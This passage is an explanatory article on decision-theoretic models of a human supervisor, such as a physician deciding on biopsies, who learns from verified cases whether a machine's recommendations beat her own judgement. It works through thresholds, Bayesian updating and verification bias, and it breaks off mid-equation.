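# Models of human supervisors overseeing machine recommendations in high-stakes decisions

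## What is the supervisor's problem, and how is it put into a model?

In medicine, logistics and other fields, computer systems now recommend decisions to a human supervisor, who makes the final decision and is accountable for it. Researchers in management science, economics and medical decision-making have built mathematical models of how the supervisor should weigh a recommendation against her own judgement, and how her opinion of the machine changes over successive cases.

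A physician must decide whether to order a biopsy. She reads the patient's scan and forms a view. A machine processes the same case and recommends for or against the biopsy, and she may follow the recommendation or overrule it. If she orders the biopsy, she learns from the result whether the patient has cancer and whether the machine was right. If she sends the patient home, there is no tissue to test, and she usually doesn't find out.

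De Véricourt and Gurkan (2023), in *Is Your Machine Better Than You?*, published in *Management Science*, model this situation to find out when a supervisor can work out from her own cases whether the machine is better than she is. They were puzzled that professionals sometimes doubt and overrule AI systems even though these systems increasingly predict better than human experts. They cite studies of medical diagnosis, warehouse work and the ordering of stock for shops. In radiology, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that physicians gave AI predictions too little weight. Observers often attribute such behaviour to distrust of algorithms, according to *Machines can make better decisions than humans, but how do we know* (2023), the announcement of de Véricourt and Gurkan's paper by their business school, ESMT Berlin.

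### The threshold for acting

Every case has a true state, which the supervisor cannot see when she decides whether to act. Acting means taking the consequential step that the case may call for, here the biopsy. It is right if the patient has the disease and wrong otherwise. The prevalence is the share of cases in which acting is right.

She can go wrong in two ways, and the two rarely cost the same. A missed cancer may kill the patient, while a needless biopsy brings pain, expense and some risk of infection. The physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer showed in the 1970s how to turn such a pair of costs into a cut-off for treating a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, set out the derivation, which needs only two quantities. The net benefit B is how much better off a patient with the disease is if the physician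 acts than if she does not. The net harm H is how much worse off a patient without the disease is if she acts. Write q for the probability that this patient has the disease. Acting then brings an expected gain of qB and an expected loss of (1 − q)H, and it is worthwhile when the gain is at least as large as the loss:

qB ≥ (1 − q)H, which rearranges to q ≥ H / (B + H) = 1 / (1 + B/H).

The right-hand side is the action threshold, the probability of disease at or above which the supervisor acts. If finding a cancer is worth four times the harm of a needless biopsy, the threshold is 1/(1 + 4), or 20%. One can also use the formula to infer this ratio from a person's threshold. *Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests* (Vickers, Cronin and colleagues, 2008) gives the example of a man who would accept a prostate biopsy at a cancer risk of 20% but not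 below it. This implies that he considers a missed cancer four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy.

Medical facts alone don't settle the threshold, because it depends on how much worse a missed cancer is judged to be than a needless biopsy. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019) explain in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* that a 10% threshold counts a missed cancer nine times as much as a needless biopsy. For skin cancer, where the biopsy is much less risky, they find even 2 or 3% plausible. For high-grade prostate cancer, they think it unreasonable to demand a risk above 20% before accepting a biopsy. *Development and external multicenter validation of a multimodal nomogram*, a 2026 study of a risk model for prostate cancer, also considers higher thresholds, comparing 20, 25 and 30%. Compared with a fixed cut-off on a blood marker, the risk model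 at 20% avoided about 12 biopsies per 100 patients and missed no additional significant cancers. At 30% it avoided 25 per 100 and missed about two more cancers. The better threshold depends on the patient, and the study suggests the higher one for people who particularly want to avoid a biopsy or who have other serious illnesses.

The threshold approach leaves a good deal out. *A Convenient Framework for Health and Medical Decision-Making Processes*, by Gouvernet, Fieschi and Giorgi, summarises its original form, which covers a single illness that the patient either has or does not have, an effective treatment, and fixed costs and benefits. Pauker and Kassirer later added the option of further testing in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), where they derived two thresholds. The physician withholds treatment below the lower one, treats at once above the upper one,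 and tests first in between. A biopsy is itself a test, so a fuller model of the clinic might need both thresholds. De Véricourt and Gurkan keep one threshold and two options, to act or not to act. Djulbegovic and colleagues also point out that the thresholds physicians apply in practice often differ from the calculated ones. In De Véricourt and Gurkan's model, however, the supervisor knows her threshold and always follows it.

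### What a reading is worth

The supervisor compares the patient's probability of disease with the threshold. She estimates that probability from two signals, her own reading and the machine's recommendation. Both are yes-or-no in the model. A positive recommendation, which advises her to act, is called a flag.

Two numbers describe how good a signal is. Sensitivity is the probability of a positive signal when acting is right, so a sensitivity of 80% means the reader catches 80 of 100 cancers. Specificity is the probability of a negative signal when acting is wrong, so a specificity of 80% means 80 of 100 healthy patients get the all-clear and 20 get a false alarm. Both numbers are fixed for a test with only two outcomes, as McNeil, Keeler and Adelstein (1975) noted in an early primer for physicians. If a test gives a score on a continuous scale, someone has to choose the cut-off between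 a yes and a no, and sensitivity and specificity depend on that choice. In the model, someone has already chosen the machine's cut-off.

The running example uses round, illustrative numbers. Prevalence and the action threshold are both 20%, and the supervisor's sensitivity and specificity are both 80%. A prevalence of 20% is plausible. In the prostate data of Vickers, Cronin and colleagues, all 740 men had been recommended for biopsy after a blood test, and 192 of them, about a quarter, had cancer.

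Suppose she sees 1,000 patients. Of these, 200 have the disease, and she reads 160 of them as positive. The other 800 are healthy, and she reads 160 of them as positive too. Her 320 positive readings therefore contain 160 real cancers, and a patient with a positive reading has a 50% chance of disease. Among her 680 negative readings there are 40 missed cancers, which makes about 6%. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, does the same calculation in one line:

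P(disease | positive) = (prevalence × sensitivity) / [prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × (1 − specificity)]

= (0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2) = 0.5.

A reader who is right 80% of the time is wrong about half of the patients she suspects, because healthy patients outnumber sick ones four to one. A small rate of false alarms among the healthy therefore produces as many positives as a high rate of detection among the sick. The effect is stronger for rarer diseases. With a prevalence of 2%, even a machine with 90% sensitivity and specificity would be right in only about 16% of its flags. According to Knowable Magazine, radiologists must therefore recognise and overrule these false alarms without throwing out the machine's rare correct diagnoses. De Véricourt and Gurkan exclude the extreme version of this problem by assuming that any signal is informative enough to decide the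 matter on its own. In their model, a positive signal alone raises the probability of disease to the threshold or above it, and a negative one alone leaves it below.

### The machine's type

Besides the state of the patient, the supervisor does not know how good the machine is. De Véricourt and Gurkan reduce the machine's quality to two possibilities, which they call types. When the machine's signal conflicts with the supervisor's, the machine's should prevail only if the machine is the better type. In the running example, sensitivity and specificity are both 90% for the better machine and 70% for the worse one.

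| Source of the signal | Sensitivity and specificity | Probability of disease after a positive signal alone | After a negative signal alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better machine | 90% | 69% | 3% |
| Supervisor | 80% | 50% | 6% |
| Worse machine | 70% | 37% | 10% |

All three sources count as informative because each row has one value above 20% and one below. If the supervisor knew which type of machine she had, she should follow the better type when they disagree and overrule the worse type. Suppose she suspects cancer and the machine advises against a biopsy. Bayes' rule applied to both signals gives a 10% probability of disease with the better machine, so she should not act, and 30% with the worse one, so she should. If instead she sees nothing and the machine flags the case, the probability is 36% with the better machine and about 13% with the worse one, so she should act only with the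 better machine.

"Better" therefore has a narrower meaning than "more accurate". It depends on the prevalence and on how bad each kind of error is, as well as on the machine. If the supervisor's threshold were 8% instead of 20%, she should order the biopsy in the first conflict even with the 90% machine, because the 10% risk would exceed her threshold. That machine would still be more accurate than she is, but it would not fit the definition of "better" because its all-clear would no longer override her suspicion.

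These calculations multiply the two signals' probabilities, which is correct only if, among patients with the same true state, the supervisor's errors are independent of the machine's. This is a strong assumption when both read the same scan, since they may well misread the same faint shadow. Agarwal and colleagues identify treating the two sources as independent as one of the errors radiologists make.

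The supervisor does not know which type of machine she has. Her belief in the machine, written b, is the probability she gives to its being the better type, and she uses it in every decision. With a belief of 60%, for instance, she estimates that the machine catches 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 70% = 82% of cancers, and she uses that figure as the machine's sensitivity in Bayes' rule.

Her belief changes when she finds out whether a recommendation was correct. To follow it over many cases, de Véricourt and Gurkan work with its log odds, the logarithm of the belief divided by its complement:

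L = log(b / (1 − b)).

A belief of 50% has log odds of zero. Positive values favour the better type, negative values favour the worse one, and certainty is at plus or minus infinity. Log odds are useful because the supervisor can account for each new piece of evidence by addition. Suppose she begins at 50%, the machine flags a patient, she orders the biopsy, and the laboratory finds cancer. The better machine flags 90% of cancers and the worse one 70%, so this result is 9/7 times as likely with the better machine. Her odds go from 1 to 9/7, her belief rises from 50% to about 56%, and her log odds rise by log(9/7), or about 0.25.

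A false alarm would have moved her belief much further, in the other direction. The better machine raises a false alarm for 10% of healthy patients and the worse one for 30%, so the odds fall to a third of their previous value, the log odds drop by 1.10, and a belief of 50% becomes 25%. If she sees the correct flag and the false alarm, in either order, she adds the two changes in log odds, gets −0.85, and holds a belief of 30%.

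### The order of events

Within a single case the model runs as follows.

1. A patient arrives, with or without the disease. The chance of disease is the prevalence.
2. The supervisor forms her own reading and sees the machine's recommendation.
3. She combines the prevalence, the two signals and her current belief in the machine into one probability of disease.
4. She acts if that probability is at or above her threshold, and otherwise does not.
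5. If she has acted, she learns the true state. The case is then a verified case, and she revises her belief in the machine. If she has not acted, she learns nothing about the state and keeps the belief she had.

Then the next patient arrives. The new patient's state is independent of the last one's, and the prevalence stays the same. The machine does not learn or receive updates, and its type is fixed throughout. Only the supervisor's belief carries over from one case to the next.

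She also never orders a biopsy to test the machine. De Véricourt and Gurkan justify this by arguing that the stakes are high enough for her to focus on the best choice for the current patient. This seems a fair description of medical ethics, but it rules out one way of learning. A supervisor who was free to experiment could biopsy some patients below the threshold to see whether the machine had been right about them.

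The supervisor in the model otherwise knows a great deal. She knows the prevalence, her own sensitivity and specificity, and her action threshold. She also knows how accurate the better and worse types of machine would be, and the only thing she does not know about her machine is which type it is. Few physicians could state their own specificity, let alone two possible accuracies for a piece of software. Gouvernet and colleagues remark that people have a poor grasp of probabilities and find it hard to quantify how much they value an outcome. The supervisor in the basic model has neither difficulty. If she still fails to find out which machine she has, the cause cannot be bad arithmetic or ignorance of her own skill, so one has to look at which cases she learns the answer to.

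## When does the supervisor overrule the machine?

The supervisor learns whether a patient has cancer only if she orders a biopsy, so her decision rule also determines what she can learn. Her signal and the machine's can combine in four ways, and in two of them they agree. If both signals are positive, she orders the biopsy, and if both are negative, she sends the patient home. Either signal alone would be enough to decide, and the second only strengthens the case, so her opinion of the machine doesn't affect what she does with these patients. In the running example, the probability of disease after two positive signals is 90% with the better machine and 70% with the worse one. After two negative signals, it is about 1% and 3%, respectively.

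Whether the supervisor overrules the machine matters only when their signals conflict, which happens often. She disagrees with the better machine on 26% of patients and with the worse one on 38%.

### The two belief thresholds

Write p for the prevalence, r for the action threshold and b for the belief in the machine. Let s and c be the supervisor's own sensitivity and specificity. She doesn't know the machine's, so she uses averages weighted by her belief, m for its sensitivity and n for its specificity:

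m = b × m₁ + (1 − b) × m₀ and n = b × n₁ + (1 − b) × n₀,

where the subscript 1 marks the better machine and 0 the worse one. If she suspects cancer and the machine advises against a biopsy, Bayes' rule gives

P(disease | she +, machine −) = p × s × (1 − m) / [p × s × (1 − m) + (1 − p) × (1 − c) × n].

The numerator is the share of patients who have cancer that she catches and the machine misses. The other term in the denominator is the share who are healthy, whom she wrongly suspects and the machine clears. If she sees nothing and the machine flags the case, the formula becomes

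P(disease | she −, machine +) = p × (1 − s) × m / [p × (1 − s) × m + (1 − p) × c × (1 − n)].

In the running example, m and n are both 0.7 + 0.2b, and the first formula simplifies to 0.3 − 0.2b. As her belief b rises from 0 to 1, the probability of disease falls from 30% to 10%, crossing her action threshold of 20% at b = 0.5. In the other conflict, the probability rises from 13% to 36% as b increases, also crossing the threshold at b = 0.5.

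De Véricourt and Gurkan prove in their Lemma 1 that each conflict has exactly one such crossing point, written b− when the machine's signal is negative and b+ when it is positive. When only she suspects cancer, she orders the biopsy if her belief is at or below b−. When only the machine's signal is positive, she orders it if her belief is at or above b+.

To find b−, set the first probability equal to r. The algebra is shorter in odds:

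[p / (1 − p)] × [s / (1 − c)] × [(1 − m) / n] = r / (1 − r).

Let k be the odds of disease before any signal, p/(1 − p), divided by the odds at the action threshold, r/(1 − r). Both m and n are straight-line functions of b, so one can substitute them and solve:

b− = [u × (1 − m₀) − n₀] / [u × (m₁ − m₀) + n₁ − n₀], where u = k × s / (1 − c).

The same steps for the other conflict give

b+ = [1 − n₀ − v × m₀] / [v × (m₁ − m₀) + n₁ − n₀], where v = k × (1 − s) / c.

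In the running example, k is 1, u is 4 and v is 1/4. Then b− = (1.2 − 0.7) / (0.8 + 0.2) = 0.5, and b+ = (0.3 − 0.175) / (0.05 + 0.2) = 0.5.

When her belief is 50%, the supervisor expects the machine to be right 80% of the time, the same as her own accuracy. In every conflict, she follows the machine if her belief is above 50%, because she then thinks it is more accurate than she is, and overrules it if her belief is below 50%. At exactly 50%, either kind of conflict puts the patient right on the action threshold, and she orders the biopsy.

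These formulas depend only on the averages m and n. For the current patient, a machine that is equally likely to be 90% or 70% accurate is therefore worth exactly as much to the supervisor as one known to be 80% accurate. Her decision rule does not account for what she could learn about the first machine's accuracy.

### What "better" has to mean

The crossing points exist because de Véricourt and Gurkan assume that, when the supervisor and the machine disagree, she should always follow a better machine and always overrule a worse one. They call this assumption Substitution. It puts each probability on one side of the action threshold when her belief that the machine is better is zero, and on the other side when that belief is one. Each probability moves in only one direction as her belief rises, so it crosses the threshold once.

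With the accuracies and prevalence of the running example, this condition holds for action thresholds between about 13% and 30%. A physician who wanted a biopsy at a 10% risk would fall outside that range. She would act on the worse machine's flag even when she saw nothing herself, because the 13% probability of disease would exceed her threshold.

A machine can substitute for the supervisor even if it makes more of one kind of error than she does. At an action threshold of 20%, a machine with 99% sensitivity and 76% specificity would qualify, although it raises more false alarms than she does. It misses so few cancers that when she suspects cancer, its all-clear cuts the probability of disease to about 1%. When only the machine flags a case, the probability is 20.5%, just enough for a biopsy. The substitution assumption does exclude a machine whose flags should overrule her but whose all-clears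 should not, or the reverse. Such machines complement the supervisor, and De Véricourt and Gurkan analyse them separately.

### Between the thresholds

The two belief thresholds coincide in the running example only because its prevalence equals its action threshold. If they differ, a middle range opens up in which neither the supervisor nor the machine wins every conflict. Keep the prevalence at 20% and vary the action threshold:

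| Action threshold | She wins every conflict | Middle range | The machine wins every conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | Belief below 19% | 19% to 75%: she acts if either signal is positive | Belief above 75% |
| 20% | Belief below 50% | None, apart from exactly 50% | Belief above 50% |
| 25% | Belief up to 25% | 25% to 71%: she acts only if both signals are positive | Belief of 71% or more |

If b− is larger than b+, as in the first row, a belief between the two thresholds satisfies both conditions for acting, so the supervisor acts on one positive signal, whether it is her own or the machine's. If b+ is larger, as in the last row, a belief between them satisfies neither condition, so she acts only if both signals are positive.

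Diagnosticians have long combined pairs of tests in these two ways. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* (Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) lists them as the OR rule, or "believe the positive", and the AND rule, or "believe the negative". The supervisor arrives at one or the other by comparing each patient's probability of disease with her action threshold, rather than by choosing a rule in advance.

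To see why, suppose her belief is 50%, so she expects the machine to be 80% accurate, and that 200 of 1,000 patients have cancer. Using only her own reading, she finds 160 cancers and orders 160 needless biopsies. If she requires two positive signals (the AND rule), she expects to find 128 cancers and order 32 needless biopsies. If she accepts either signal (the OR rule), she expects to find 192 cancers and order 288 needless biopsies. Compared with her own reading, the AND rule misses 32 more cancers and avoids 128 needless biopsies, or four per cancer. The OR rule finds 32 more cancers and adds 128 needless biopsies, again four per cancer. An action threshold of 25% implies that a missed cancer is as bad as three needless biopsies, so avoiding four for each cancer missed is worthwhile and she requires both signals. At 15%, a missed cancer is as bad as nearly six, so she accepts either.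 At 20%, it is as bad as exactly four, so neither rule improves on her own reading, which is why the middle range vanishes.

In the middle range, she overrules the machine in only one direction. With an action threshold of 25%, she accepts every all-clear and rejects every flag that her own reading does not support. She does this even at a belief of 60%, when she expects the machine to be right 82% of the time and herself only 80%, because an unsupported flag then implies a 22% probability of disease, which is below her threshold. Someone watching might well conclude that she disliked the machine, an inference that ESMT Berlin warns against in general. At an action threshold of 15%, the reverse can happen, and she orders biopsies based on flags from a machine that she thinks is less accurate than she is.

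All these figures again assume that her errors are independent of the machine's, as is common in work on medical decisions. *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making* attributes this practice to the simpler mathematics and to manufacturers typically not reporting how the errors of different tests are related. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), an experimental study of how people respond to AI recommendations, explains that without independence, the supervisor would need to know how often the machine gives each recommendation for each combination of the patient's true state and her own reading. Few supervisors could find out these frequencies.

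But shared errors may matter less for the decision itself than one would expect. In the extreme case, the more accurate of the two errs only on patients whom the other also gets wrong, so the more accurate one is right whenever they disagree. If that is the machine, a patient whom only it flags certainly has cancer, rather than having a 36% chance of it, and a patient whom only it clears is certainly healthy. In the running example, both belief thresholds remain at 50% even then, so she decides just as before and still picks the right side, although she is wrong about how much each disagreement tells her.

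### Why she never experiments

De Véricourt and Gurkan exclude experiments from the decision rule, citing the high stakes. In their model, an experiment would always be an extra biopsy, because the supervisor learns nothing by withholding one.

*A Smoothed Analysis of the Greedy Algorithm for the Linear Contextual Bandit* (2018) gives two reasons why decision makers who see only the results of the options they take often don't experiment. They may care more about the short term, or they may find it repugnant to give a patient a drug they believe is inferior for the sake of better statistics. A parole board has the same difficulty with a prisoner it considers dangerous, since it would have to release the prisoner to find out whether it was right. Both reasons lead to the same decision rule in the model.

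*Outcome-adaptive randomization in clinical trials* takes up Joseph Lellouch and Daniel Schwartz's distinction between individual ethics, which seeks the greatest benefit for each patient at the moment of treatment, and collective ethics, which seeks the greatest total benefit for the group. The supervisor, like the scrupulous physician, always follows individual ethics. On the collective view, high stakes are a weaker excuse, because when stakes are high, not knowing which machine she has also does more harm to all her later patients.

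How much an experiment harms the present patient depends on which patient the supervisor picks. Suppose her belief is 70% and her action threshold is 20%, which means a missed cancer is as bad as four needless biopsies. If she suspects cancer and the machine does not, the probability of disease is 16%. Measured in needless biopsies, a biopsy then has an expected benefit of 0.16 × 4 = 0.64 and an expected harm of 0.84, so the patient loses 0.2 on balance. If neither suspects cancer, the probability is about 1% and the loss is 0.94, nearly a full needless biopsy. The appeal to high stakes is convincing for patients of this second kind. For patients just below the threshold, the expected loss is small, and a supervisor who still refuses to experiment is applying a strict principle.

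An algorithm can sometimes learn without experimenting. In *Mostly Exploration-Free Algorithms for Contextual Bandits*, Bastani, Bayati and Khosravi (2017) studied "greedy" algorithms, which always take the option that currently looks best for the individual at hand. Such an algorithm can settle permanently on the wrong policy. But they proved that with two options, its cumulative losses grow no faster than those of the best experimenting algorithms, provided that individuals vary enough. Each option then looks best for a wide enough range of people that the algorithm keeps learning about both.

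The supervisor's patients differ only in two yes-or-no signals, and when she chooses to send a patient home, the other of her two options being to act, she never learns whether she was right. Qi and Wang (2026), in *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, therefore give two reasons why she may not learn which machine she has. One is a lack of exploration, and the other is verification bias, the distortion that comes from checking the machine only in the cases where she acts.

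## When does experience show the supervisor whether the machine is better?

The supervisor never experiments, but whatever she believes, she orders biopsies for some of her patients and so keeps gathering evidence about the machine. The evidence from these patients may be biased, and the size of the bias depends on whose signal decides who gets a biopsy and on how common the disease is.

### How a verified case changes her belief

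After each biopsy, and only then, the supervisor multiplies her odds that the machine is the better type by a ratio of two likelihoods:

new odds = old odds × P(signal | true state, better machine) / P(signal | true state, worse machine).

The running example has so far covered a correct flag and a false alarm. A biopsy can also show that an all-clear was right or wrong:

| Machine's signal | Biopsy result | Probability of this signal, better machine | Probability of this signal, worse machine | Change in log odds |
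|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag | Cancer | 90% | 70% | +0.25 |
| All-clear | Cancer | 10% | 30% | −1.10 |
| All-clear | No cancer | 90% | 70% | +0.25 |
| Flag | No cancer | 10% | 30% | −1.10 |

When the supervisor judges which machine she has, one error cancels about 4.4 correct recommendations. She can weigh errors this heavily without being prejudiced against machines, because the better machine makes a third as many errors as the worse one but only 9/7 times as many correct recommendations. An error is therefore much stronger evidence than a correct recommendation. The rule leaves some evidence unused, because the machine's signals for the patients she sends home would also help her slightly in judging its type.

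The drift is the average change per case in the supervisor's log odds that the machine is better, with unverified cases counted as zero. If the drift stays constant, then by the law of large numbers her log odds go to plus infinity and her belief to 100% when the drift is positive, and her belief goes to zero when it is negative. She therefore learns the truth from experience if the drift is positive with a better machine and negative with a worse one.

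### If she decides alone

De Véricourt and Gurkan first consider a supervisor who ignores the machine when she decides. She orders a biopsy whenever her own reading is positive, and only afterwards compares the result with the machine's signal.

In the running example, she reads 32% of patients as positive and biopsies only them. The better machine is right about 90% of these patients, so each biopsy changes her log odds by 0.9 × 0.251 − 0.1 × 1.099 = +0.116 on average, and the drift per case is 0.32 × 0.116 ≈ +0.037. The worse machine is right about 70% of them, so the average change per biopsy is 0.7 × 0.251 − 0.3 × 1.099 = −0.154, and the drift is about −0.049 per case.

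Both signs are correct, and this doesn't depend on the numbers chosen. The average of +0.116 is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. For two distributions P and Q over the same outcomes x, it is

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) × log[P(x) / Q(x)].

Here the outcomes are the machine's possible signals for a patient whose true state is known. The logarithm is the amount by which an outcome favours P over Q, and the sum is its average when P is true. Gibbs' inequality guarantees that this average is positive unless P and Q are identical, so evidence favours the true hypothesis on average. The drift is made up of such divergences when the machine is better, so it must be positive, and of their negatives when the machine is worse, so it must be negative. This is the core of de Véricourt and Gurkan's Theorem 1, which states that a supervisor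 who decides alone always learns which machine she has.

She also learns fairly quickly. For her belief to rise from 50% to 99%, her log odds have to increase by 4.6, which takes about 40 biopsies, or 125 patients.

She still verifies only the patients she biopsies, half of whom have cancer, compared with a fifth of all her patients. But she chose them by her own reading, which is independent of the machine's signal given a patient's true state. She therefore sees the machine's flags and all-clears in their true proportions, both among the biopsied patients who have cancer and among those who don't. All four rows of the table occur, as the Kullback–Leibler argument requires.

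In the basic model, a supervisor who always goes by her own reading gets an undistorted view of the machine, though she may make worse decisions. ESMT Berlin suggested the opposite in its announcement, saying that consistently overriding a machine can reinforce biased learning.

### If she always follows the machine

Now suppose she does whatever the machine recommends. She biopsies only the patients it flags, so she never verifies an all-clear, and the two middle rows of the table disappear. She sees the machine's successes only among patients with cancer and its errors only among healthy patients, because everyone it clears goes home without a biopsy. The balance between good and bad news about the machine then depends on how many patients are sick.

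In the notation of the belief thresholds, with i equal to 1 for the better machine and 0 for the worse one, the drift is

p × mᵢ × log(m₁/m₀) − (1 − p) × (1 − nᵢ) × log[(1 − n₀)/(1 − n₁)].

The first term is the share of patients who are correctly flagged, multiplied by what each correct flag adds to her log odds. The second is the share who are falsely flagged, multiplied by what each false flag takes away. In the running example, the drift is 0.226p − 0.110(1 − p) with the better machine and 0.176p − 0.330(1 − p) with the worse one. The two critical prevalences, at which the drift is zero, are about 33% with the better machine and about 65% with the worse one.

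Setting the general expression to zero shows where they come from:

p / (1 − p) = [(1 − nᵢ) / mᵢ] × log[(1 − n₀)/(1 − n₁)] / log(m₁/m₀).

The ratio of logarithms is 4.4, so one false flag cancels 4.4 correct ones. Her belief therefore holds steady when 81% of the machine's flags are correct. The better machine reaches that share when 33% of patients have cancer. The worse one raises more false alarms and catches fewer cancers, so it reaches it only when 65% do.

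The formula includes neither the action threshold nor the supervisor's own accuracy, so training her to read scans better would not change either critical prevalence.

Theorem 2 follows from the signs of the drift. A supervisor who always follows the machine becomes certain that it is the worse type when prevalence is below 33%, and that it is the better type when prevalence is above 65%, whichever type it actually is. She reliably learns the truth only when prevalence is between these two values. At each threshold, the drift is zero for one type of machine, and if she has that type, her belief fluctuates without ever settling.

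### What happens when she uses her own rule

In the full model, the supervisor switches between these two ways of deciding. In the running example, she follows the machine when her belief is above 50% and decides alone when it is below, so the drift depends on her current belief. The next table gives the drift for three prevalences, with the action threshold set equal to the prevalence in each case to keep the switch at 50%.

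| Prevalence | Machine | Drift while she follows it | Drift while she decides alone | Her belief in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Better | −0.043 | +0.037 | Never settles |
| 20% | Worse | −0.228 | −0.049 | Goes to 0%, correctly |
| 50% | Better | +0.058 | +0.058 | Goes to 100%, correctly |
| 50% | Worse | −0.077 | −0.077 | Goes to 0%, correctly |
| 70% | Better | +0.125 | +0.072 | Goes to 100%, correctly |
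| 70% | Worse | +0.024 | −0.095 | Goes to 0% or, wrongly, to 100% |

In Theorems 3 and 4, de Véricourt and Gurkan prove general conditions under which the supervisor learns whether the machine is better. If the machine is better, she learns the truth when the prevalence is above the first critical value; otherwise, her belief oscillates forever. If the machine is worse, she learns the truth when the prevalence is at or below the second critical value. Above that value, she still becomes certain, but with positive probability she becomes certain of the wrong answer. Their 2022 working paper described such results as "fundamental limitations in determining whether machines make better decisions than experts".

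### A good machine and a rare disease

Suppose the supervisor has the better machine and currently follows it for 100 typical patients, at a prevalence of 20%. The machine flags 18 of the 20 patients with cancer and 8 of the 80 healthy ones, so she orders 26 biopsies. Each correct flag adds 0.25 to her log odds that she has the better machine, or 4.5 in total, and each false flag subtracts 1.10, or 8.8 in total. Her log odds therefore fall by about 4.3. If she kept following the machine throughout, an initial belief of 90% would fall to 11%.

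The machine was right about 90 of these patients, including 72 healthy people whom it spared a biopsy, but the supervisor has no biopsy results for those 72. She has seen results only for the 26 patients for whom it recommended acting, and it was wrong about 8 of them. Her update rule counts this as evidence against the machine being better, because she never sees the 72 correct recommendations that would make up for the false alarms.

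The supervisor's belief that the machine is better won't fall as far as 11%, because she stops following the machine once her belief drops below 50%. She then biopsies the patients she herself suspects, who make up 32 of the next 100, and half of them have cancer. The machine flags 14.4 of the 16 with cancer and clears 14.4 of the 16 without it. These 28.8 correct signals add 7.2 to her log odds and its 3.2 errors subtract 3.5, for a net gain of about 3.7. Half of the 7.2 comes from correct all-clears, which she learns were correct only because she overruled them and did the biopsies. Her belief recovers, she starts to follow the machine again, and its false alarms begin to lower her belief again.

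The supervisor loses confidence in the machine when she follows it and regains confidence when she overrules it. Her belief that the machine is better crosses 50% infinitely often, though it can move far from 50% for a while, for instance after a run of false alarms.

When the prevalence and the action threshold differ, the middle range of beliefs between them changes the level of belief at which she hesitates, but she still hesitates. Suppose the prevalence stays at 20% and the action threshold rises to 25%. Between beliefs of 25% and 71%, she then requires two positive signals, and the drift with a better machine is about +0.019. Her belief rises to 71%, where she begins to follow every flag, and then falls back. With an action threshold of 15%, she accepts either signal in the middle range, the drift there is about −0.024, and her belief hovers around 19% instead. Two physicians with the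 same skill and the same excellent machine could therefore hold very different opinions of it for their whole careers, only because they disagree about how bad it is to miss a cancer.

An oscillating random walk follows one random walk below some level and another above it. *The oscillating random walk on ℤ* (2022) studies such walks on the integers, including those that only rise on the negative side and only fall on the positive side, and gives a condition under which the walk keeps returning. Such a condition matters when single steps can be arbitrarily large. But the supervisor's log odds never move by more than 1.10 at a time, and they drift back towards the middle from both sides, so de Véricourt and Gurkan can show that the log odds always return.

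*Active learning with a misspecified prior* (Fudenberg, Romanyuk and Strack, 2017) recounts Nyarko's example of a similar cycle in pricing. Customers hardly react to price when it is low and react strongly when it is high, but the seller assumes they are equally sensitive at every price level. He raises the low price when he sees that customers don't mind paying it, then lowers the high price when he sees that they do. As with the supervisor, each action produces evidence against the belief that led to it.

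Unlike the seller, whose beliefs exclude the truth, the supervisor correctly believes that she has one of two machines. Fudenberg and colleagues point out that the beliefs of someone who allows for the truth and uses Bayes' rule eventually converge. The supervisor's beliefs can fail to converge only because her update rule leaves some evidence unused.

Even if beliefs converged, they would not always converge to the truth. *Persistent Misperception with Correctly Specified Models, Part I* (2026) analyses a decision maker who estimates the slope of a line while choosing, by her own actions, the points at which she observes it. As she revises her estimate by smaller amounts, her actions vary less and yield even less information, so she can settle near a wrong answer even if she never held a dogmatic belief. The supervisor keeps receiving information because she orders biopsies at every level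 of belief. Her problem is which patients those biopsies come from.

Fudenberg and colleagues raise the objection to their own model that the supervisor should notice she keeps switching back and forth. For her, at least, the pattern would be hard to spot. While she follows the better machine at 20% prevalence, the change in her log odds per case has a mean (the drift) of 0.043 and a standard deviation of about 0.33. She would have to see about 60 patients before the accumulated drift was as large as the random fluctuations, and by then she would often have switched sides several times.

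An outsider who understood the model could learn more from the supervisor's behaviour than she does. At 20% prevalence, if the machine were worse, her belief that it is better would fall from 50% to 1% in a little under 100 patients on average, and she would soon stop following it for good. If she is still going back and forth after several hundred patients, the machine is almost certainly the better one. De Véricourt and Gurkan write that their findings suggest guidelines for fully adopting or rejecting a machine. For rare conditions, one such guideline would be to treat long hesitation as a reason to adopt it.

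### A bad machine and a common disease

The opposite failure occurs only when prevalence is high, as it might be in a clinic that sees only strongly suspicious cases. Suppose the prevalence and the action threshold are both 70%, and the supervisor follows the worse machine. Of 100 patients, 70 have cancer. The machine flags 49 of them, along with 9 of the 30 healthy patients. The correct flags add 12.3 to her log odds and the false ones subtract 9.9, for a net gain of about 2.4. She becomes more confident in the machine even though it missed 21 cancers and she would have missed only 14 on her own.

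About 84% of this machine's flags are correct, mainly because most of the patients are sick. That is slightly more than the 81% needed to sustain her belief. Her update rule accounts for the fact that the worse machine flags only 70% of cancers, but she doesn't see the 30% it misses, and a few false alarms among the few healthy patients can't make up for that missing evidence.

If her belief falls below 50%, she decides alone and discovers the machine's misses. The machine is wrong on 18.6 of the 62 patients per 100 whom she now biopsies, and her log odds fall by about 9.5. The drift therefore pushes her belief away from 50% on both sides, so experience confirms whichever view of the machine she already holds. After finitely many switches, she stays on one side forever.

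Which side she ends up on depends on her initial belief and on luck with the first patients. One can put a lower limit on the risk. Let θ be the positive number that solves

0.49 × (7/9)^θ + 0.09 × 3^θ + 0.42 = 1,

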